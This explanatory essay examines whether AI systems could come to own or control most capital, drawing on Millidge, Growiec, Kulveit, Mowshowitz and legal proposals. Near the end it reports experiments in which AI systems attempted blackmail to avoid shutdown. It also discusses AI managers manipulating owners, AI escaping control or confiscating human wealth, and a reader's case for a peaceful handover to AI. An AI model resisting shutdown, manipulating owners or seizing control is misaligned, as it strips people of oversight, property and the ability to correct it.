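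They see more promise in two policies that reach the income from hardware. Universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, which a tax on capital could fund. Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in productive assets. If the capital tax is high enough, both can spread income widely, but basic income leaves ownership as concentrated as before. It also has to rise with capital income to remain significant, and the owners have a reason to lobby against that, whereas basic capital grows with the economy automatically. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again.

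The difference resembles the one between spending recaptured wealth and keeping it. This favours basic capital, but only if the stakes come from AI-owned firms, because dividing human-owned shares more evenly among humans doesn't change humanity's total share. A single grant of shares would also leak away like any other human holding, so the transfers would have to continue. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Garman that comes closer. It would require large firms to give part of their stock market value to a public fund for everyone. The plan could tie each firm's contribution to its domestic sales, so that firms couldn't avoid contributing by moving abroad.

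### A human economy beside an AI economy

Growiec and colleagues also describe the future Millidge has in mind. In their "dual human–TAI economy" (TAI stands for transformative AI), AI systems control the proceeds of their own work and buy hardware with them. They respect human property, so humans and AIs accumulate capital in parallel. The AI-owned share of capital still approaches 100%, because the AI economy grows much faster than the human one. Inequality among humans may even decline, since they are all in the slower economy.

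This agrees with Millidge but adds little independent evidence. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave savings behaviour and market structure unspecified, so they do not derive the AI systems' advantage from a leak of a given size or from a difference in saving rates.

They do observe that, for inequality within a country, it makes no difference whether income goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems. Foreign ownership is therefore a useful stand-in for AI ownership. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, simulates a country like Britain that pays licence fees to foreign owners of AI. With fees of roughly an eighth of output, the foreigners' share of the country's capital gradually rises to about 70%. If the fees grow to as much as half of output, the foreigners end up with almost everything.

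Corporate taxes, robot taxes and token taxes mostly miss this income in the simulation, and a wealth tax on residents cannot reach what foreigners own. A government can reach the income by taxing it at the source, either as AI revenue earned in the country or as a licence fee crossing the border. An AI system operating inside the country might send no payment across a border, so the government would have to identify which firms and accounts the system controlled. Korinek and Lockwood suggest corporate income tax as a starting point, because it already applies to legal entities that are not human. But its deductions for depreciation and interest exempt much of the ordinary return on capital, which a tax on AI-owned wealth would need to capture.

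Growiec and colleagues analyse inequality among humans and assume that no AI takeover occurs. They do not claim that their policies would keep the AI-owned share from approaching one. If AI systems stopped respecting human property, perhaps in a conflict over energy, land or minerals, they could set human incomes at any level, including zero. Even in the peaceful dual economy, Growiec and colleagues think the fate of the human part would depend on factors outside their analysis, such as whether the AI systems' goals were compatible with human ones.

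## Why owning an AI company may not mean controlling it

Millidge's fifth mechanism does not require humans to lose any wealth. He argues that they could own every share in every company and still have little say over what those companies do. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which an owner (the principal) relies on a manager (the agent) who knows more than the owner and may want something different.

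Shareholders already struggle to control the companies they own. Managers work on one company all day, know its people, and have most of the legal power to act for it. An index-fund investor owns small stakes in hundreds of companies. If she has $10,000 spread evenly over 500 of them, and spends a week learning enough to push one into raising its value by 1%, she gains 20 cents. Nearly all the benefit goes to other shareholders, who have just as little reason to do the work. Millidge concludes that shareholders can usually restrain only the worst abuses.

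Millidge expects the gap between ownership and control to widen when AI systems run companies. They would be smarter than the shareholders, have more information, and coordinate better with each other, and they would often work in new industries that outsiders hardly understand. They would also be faster. At a hundred times human speed, they would do a century's worth of managing between annual meetings. Humanity might therefore lose control of the economy long before it lost ownership, while shareholders still voted and collected dividends.

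### Shares without control

Companies can also separate ownership from control deliberately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in the documents it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy.

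A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single "Class F" share in Anthropic. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, and new share issues cannot dilute it. All the ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9%. A separate trust elects a majority of the board. Anthropic warns share buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to a shareholder vote.

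The founders also have about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. They would then own about 2% of Anthropic but still control 50.1% of the vote, as long as at least three of them remained and most of them agreed on how to vote. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

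The people with power here are human insiders. The public shareholders lack control because they accepted those terms, not because cleverer managers outwitted them, so the case doesn't test Millidge's forecast about AI managers. It does show that investors will give up control if they like the company enough. In 2025, 41% of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

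These investors have not obviously lost money as a result. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because only the most attractive companies can insist on such terms, but the figures fit Millidge's view that owners can grow richer without being in charge.

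### If the managers are loyal

The principal-agent problem exists only if managers and owners want different things. The LessWrong reader who imagined industrialists working loyally for the aristocrats pointed out that loyal, competitive AI systems would remove the problem. The reader thought humans would then probably keep most of the capital, even if some unaligned AI systems were also at work, provided nobody used violence.

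This is a good reply, and it applies to small shareholders as well as large ones. The investor with 20 cents at stake can't justify spending a week studying one company, but a cheap and loyal AI adviser could read the accounts of all 500 companies and vote her shares.

Owners may not need to understand their companies to benefit from them. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant said he had very little sense of what the companies in his portfolio were doing, and suspected that many chief executives did not understand most of what their own companies did. People still buy shares because companies serve their shareholders reasonably well. He expected AI-run companies to return most of their surplus to shareholders too. That would protect humanity's income and its share of wealth, but it would not give people much control.

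It also matters whom an AI manager is loyal to. One that faithfully obeyed Anthropic's founders would leave the other shareholders no more powerful than before. In the same discussion, another participant argued that anyone with a loyal AI adviser could ask where a proposed arrangement would lead and refuse it if the answer was human disempowerment. Critics replied that knowing the danger may not be enough. AI companies already build systems they consider dangerous because they expect competitors to build them anyway, and owners under the same pressure might knowingly hand over control.

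Loyalty also becomes hard to define when the manager can change what the owner wants. Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, compares people dealing with much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. Her parents can often change what she wants without force, by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. The law protects children from some kinds of influence, and Kulveit suggests that adults may need similar protection. Without it, an AI manager could fully satisfy its owner by persuading her to approve of whatever it was doing.

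### What a property right rests on

Millidge assumes that courts will keep upholding property rights. In a February 2026 essay, Kulveit argues that economists make this assumption so routinely that they don't notice it. In practice, a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company. It is enforceable only while the state can detect violations, is willing to act on them, and has a monopoly on violence. Some owners under communist and colonial governments lost everything when those in power stopped recognising their claims.

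Kulveit also warns against basing a forecast on many such assumptions. If an analysis depends on ten independent ones, each 60% likely to be right, the chance that all ten hold is 0.6%. This is a problem for anyone who predicts that human owners will stay in charge. It matters less to Millidge, who assumes secure property rights only for the sake of argument.

Mowshowitz takes the argument about power further in *Dos Capital*. He expects people to lose control of the state too once they contribute almost nothing to the economy or to military strength. If humans still held much of the wealth at that point, AI systems could agree to confiscate it while respecting each other's property. He notes that other groups have lost their wealth this way after losing power. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it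 at the sea.

If Kulveit and Mowshowitz are right, even Millidge's peaceful scenario is too optimistic. Taxes and universal basic capital would not help much either, because the same state would have to enforce them. However, the state would not necessarily be weak. One of Millidge's readers suggested that armies and police forces will be among the first to build very powerful AI, and that their main purpose is to defend the existing order. In that case, human property would be about as secure as human control over those AI systems.

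People could also lose their capital without violence or open lawbreaking. According to another LessWrong essay, on whether investors could keep their wealth after AGI, capital will rise in value and buying and holding shares will remain a sound strategy, but shareholders may no longer be able to monitor and defend what they own. For example, a company's main shareholders might arrange for another firm they have invested in to buy the company at a low price. Or a company might hire its most important investors and pay them large salaries instead of paying dividends to all shareholders.

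Laws that protect minority shareholders forbid much of this, but a shareholder has to know about it before she can sue. Millidge imagines an extreme case in which malware shows an investor forged news reports that a company has collapsed, and a forged account balance to match. That deception seems easy to expose, since she could visit her bank or talk to other investors. Complicated legal manoeuvres are more plausible, and could succeed under the peace and rule of law that Millidge assumes. A loyal AI adviser would help here too, if the investor could be sure it was loyal to her.

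### Can an AI system own anything?

AI systems have no property rights today, and several American states have passed laws to keep it that way. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy summarises Tennessee's law as excluding AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines of any type from the legal definition of "person".

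Lawmakers' main concern has been liability, not AI wealth. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI for accidents, and James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports a similar aim in Kentucky. But Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) also mentions companies that have named AI-powered robots as chief executives. Ohio's bill, which was still pending in June 2026, comes closest to Millidge's concern. It would prohibit AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

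Laws can bar AI systems from formally owning companies, but such laws don't prevent informal control. For example, Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires company directors to be human, but that rule alone does not stop directors from approving everything an AI system recommends.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose to make such arrangements visible through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and no one could act on the A-corp's behalf without it. The manager could then pass limited permissions to other AI systems.

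A-corps are meant to make AI systems accountable. It is hard to punish an AI agent that can copy itself, merge with others or vanish, but a court can take an A-corp's money. Since AI systems need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, its managers would have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources and disappear. A register showing who owned each A-corp would also help a government tax AI-controlled wealth.

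In some ways, though, the proposal would write Millidge's fifth mechanism into law. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to pursue coherent goals, which they say would generally match those of the companies' senior AI managers. AI systems could therefore control a growing pool of capital while humans still legally owned the companies.

Others would go further and let AI systems own property. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that this would make people safer, because an AI system without rights can pursue its own goals only by deceiving people or escaping. If it could earn and spend money legally, it would usually do better by trading. Even an AI system that wanted only to make paperclips could buy them, and would risk losing everything if it turned to crime. Humans would still own land, businesses and investments, and could live off them as retired people do now.

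A critic replied that AI systems would still have an incentive to cheat, whatever the law allowed. An AI system that can own property can make more paperclips than one that cannot, but it might make even more if it could also secretly release a pandemic and profit from the aftermath. Millidge answered that people with very different aims mostly cooperate because laws and institutions make it worthwhile. The critic thought this underestimated how strongly people want to fit in with others, a trait that AI systems may not share.

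Giving AI systems property rights might reduce the risk of conflict, but it would not preserve humanity's share of wealth. Mowshowitz argues that AI systems will find it hard to do business without these rights, but that if they have them, they will end up owning everything, even without taking anything from a human.

### Keeping long-term agency human

Millidge's remedy is meant to prevent both outcomes. He would not allow AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. Humanity would keep a monopoly on coherent, long-term agency, while AI systems followed human instructions and had no lasting goals of their own. Agents that automate a business process or organise an event would still be allowed. Regulators could require a human in the loop, or at least systems that people can audit and control. He points out that regulation has held back nuclear power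 and genetic engineering for what he considers much weaker reasons.

Millidge does not expect the monopoly to last forever. He thinks some AI systems will eventually escape human control, and that in a large and varied population, those that copy themselves will spread, as cancer cells do. By then, people will need enough loyal AI systems to stop any of these from gathering much power. He wants to gain time until humans can upload their minds and merge with AI, after which they could live with it as equals. One reader doubted that this would bring equality, because there would be many levels of enhancement and those who reached the highest could use their advantage to stay ahead of everyone else.

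Millidge believes companies have little reason to want long-term agents, which would make the plan easier to carry out. Another reader disagreed and expected companies to pursue such agents quickly. The reader argued that an employee who can work towards distant goals is worth more than one who can handle only short tasks, and is probably better at staying on task.

The AI products of 2026 support that reader's view. At the start of the year, Arbel and colleagues could already cite AI systems that completed software tasks that take experts nearly five hours, and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, that could direct up to 100 other agents. By December, leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Mowshowitz says the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI in a self-reinforcing cycle. Anthropic told investors that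 it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

All these agents still work for somebody. A company has good reason to buy an agent that can run a project for months, but much less reason to buy one that keeps its own earnings. Millidge's claim therefore looks wrong for agents that can do long tasks but still plausible for agents that work for themselves.

That makes part of his remedy expensive. Forbidding AI systems to hold their own money would cost businesses little, but limiting how long the systems can work without supervision would rule out some of the most valuable products. The ban on holding money would also protect people less, because a loosely supervised agent pursuing its own goals could do a great deal with a company's money without owning any of it. Arbel and colleagues expect agents to become more independent and less closely monitored, and point out that agents already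 develop subgoals that nobody chose. In some experiments, AI systems have attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

### Would a peaceful handover be bad?

One reader accepted nearly all of Millidge's argument but did not think the outcome was necessarily bad. People with strong loyalty to the human species will dislike seeing its influence shrink. But if sophisticated AI agents deserve a say in the future, as human children do, a gradual and peaceful handover is much less troubling. The aristocracy could perhaps have kept its power for a few more decades by holding back the Industrial Revolution. Instead, many aristocrats gained from industry, and some came to care more about other people's welfare than about their class's dominance.

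The essay in favour of AI property rights makes a related argument from preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is whether beings get what they want. If AI systems have preferences as sophisticated as ours, counting only human preferences seems arbitrary.

Another reader asked whether this meant surrendering in advance to whoever takes over, and if so, whether he could have all the first reader's possessions. He argued that people can make any defeat look desirable by adopting the winner's values. He was more concerned about whether the AI systems would care about people, and saw no obvious reason to expect that they would. Someone else made a similar point about the powerful in general, citing how few people have become vegan out of concern for animals.

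The comparison with the aristocrats is also optimistic because they lost power to other humans. Their descendants had the same legal rights as everyone else and could earn a living by working. People in a fully automated economy would have to rely on their property or on the goodwill of those in control.

It is also uncertain whether AI systems can benefit from a handover. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25–30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. If they never do, and only conscious beings matter morally, handing them the future would benefit nobody. A preference utilitarian might still give their goals moral weight. People could decide to share power later but might be unable to take it back, so this uncertainty favours waiting.
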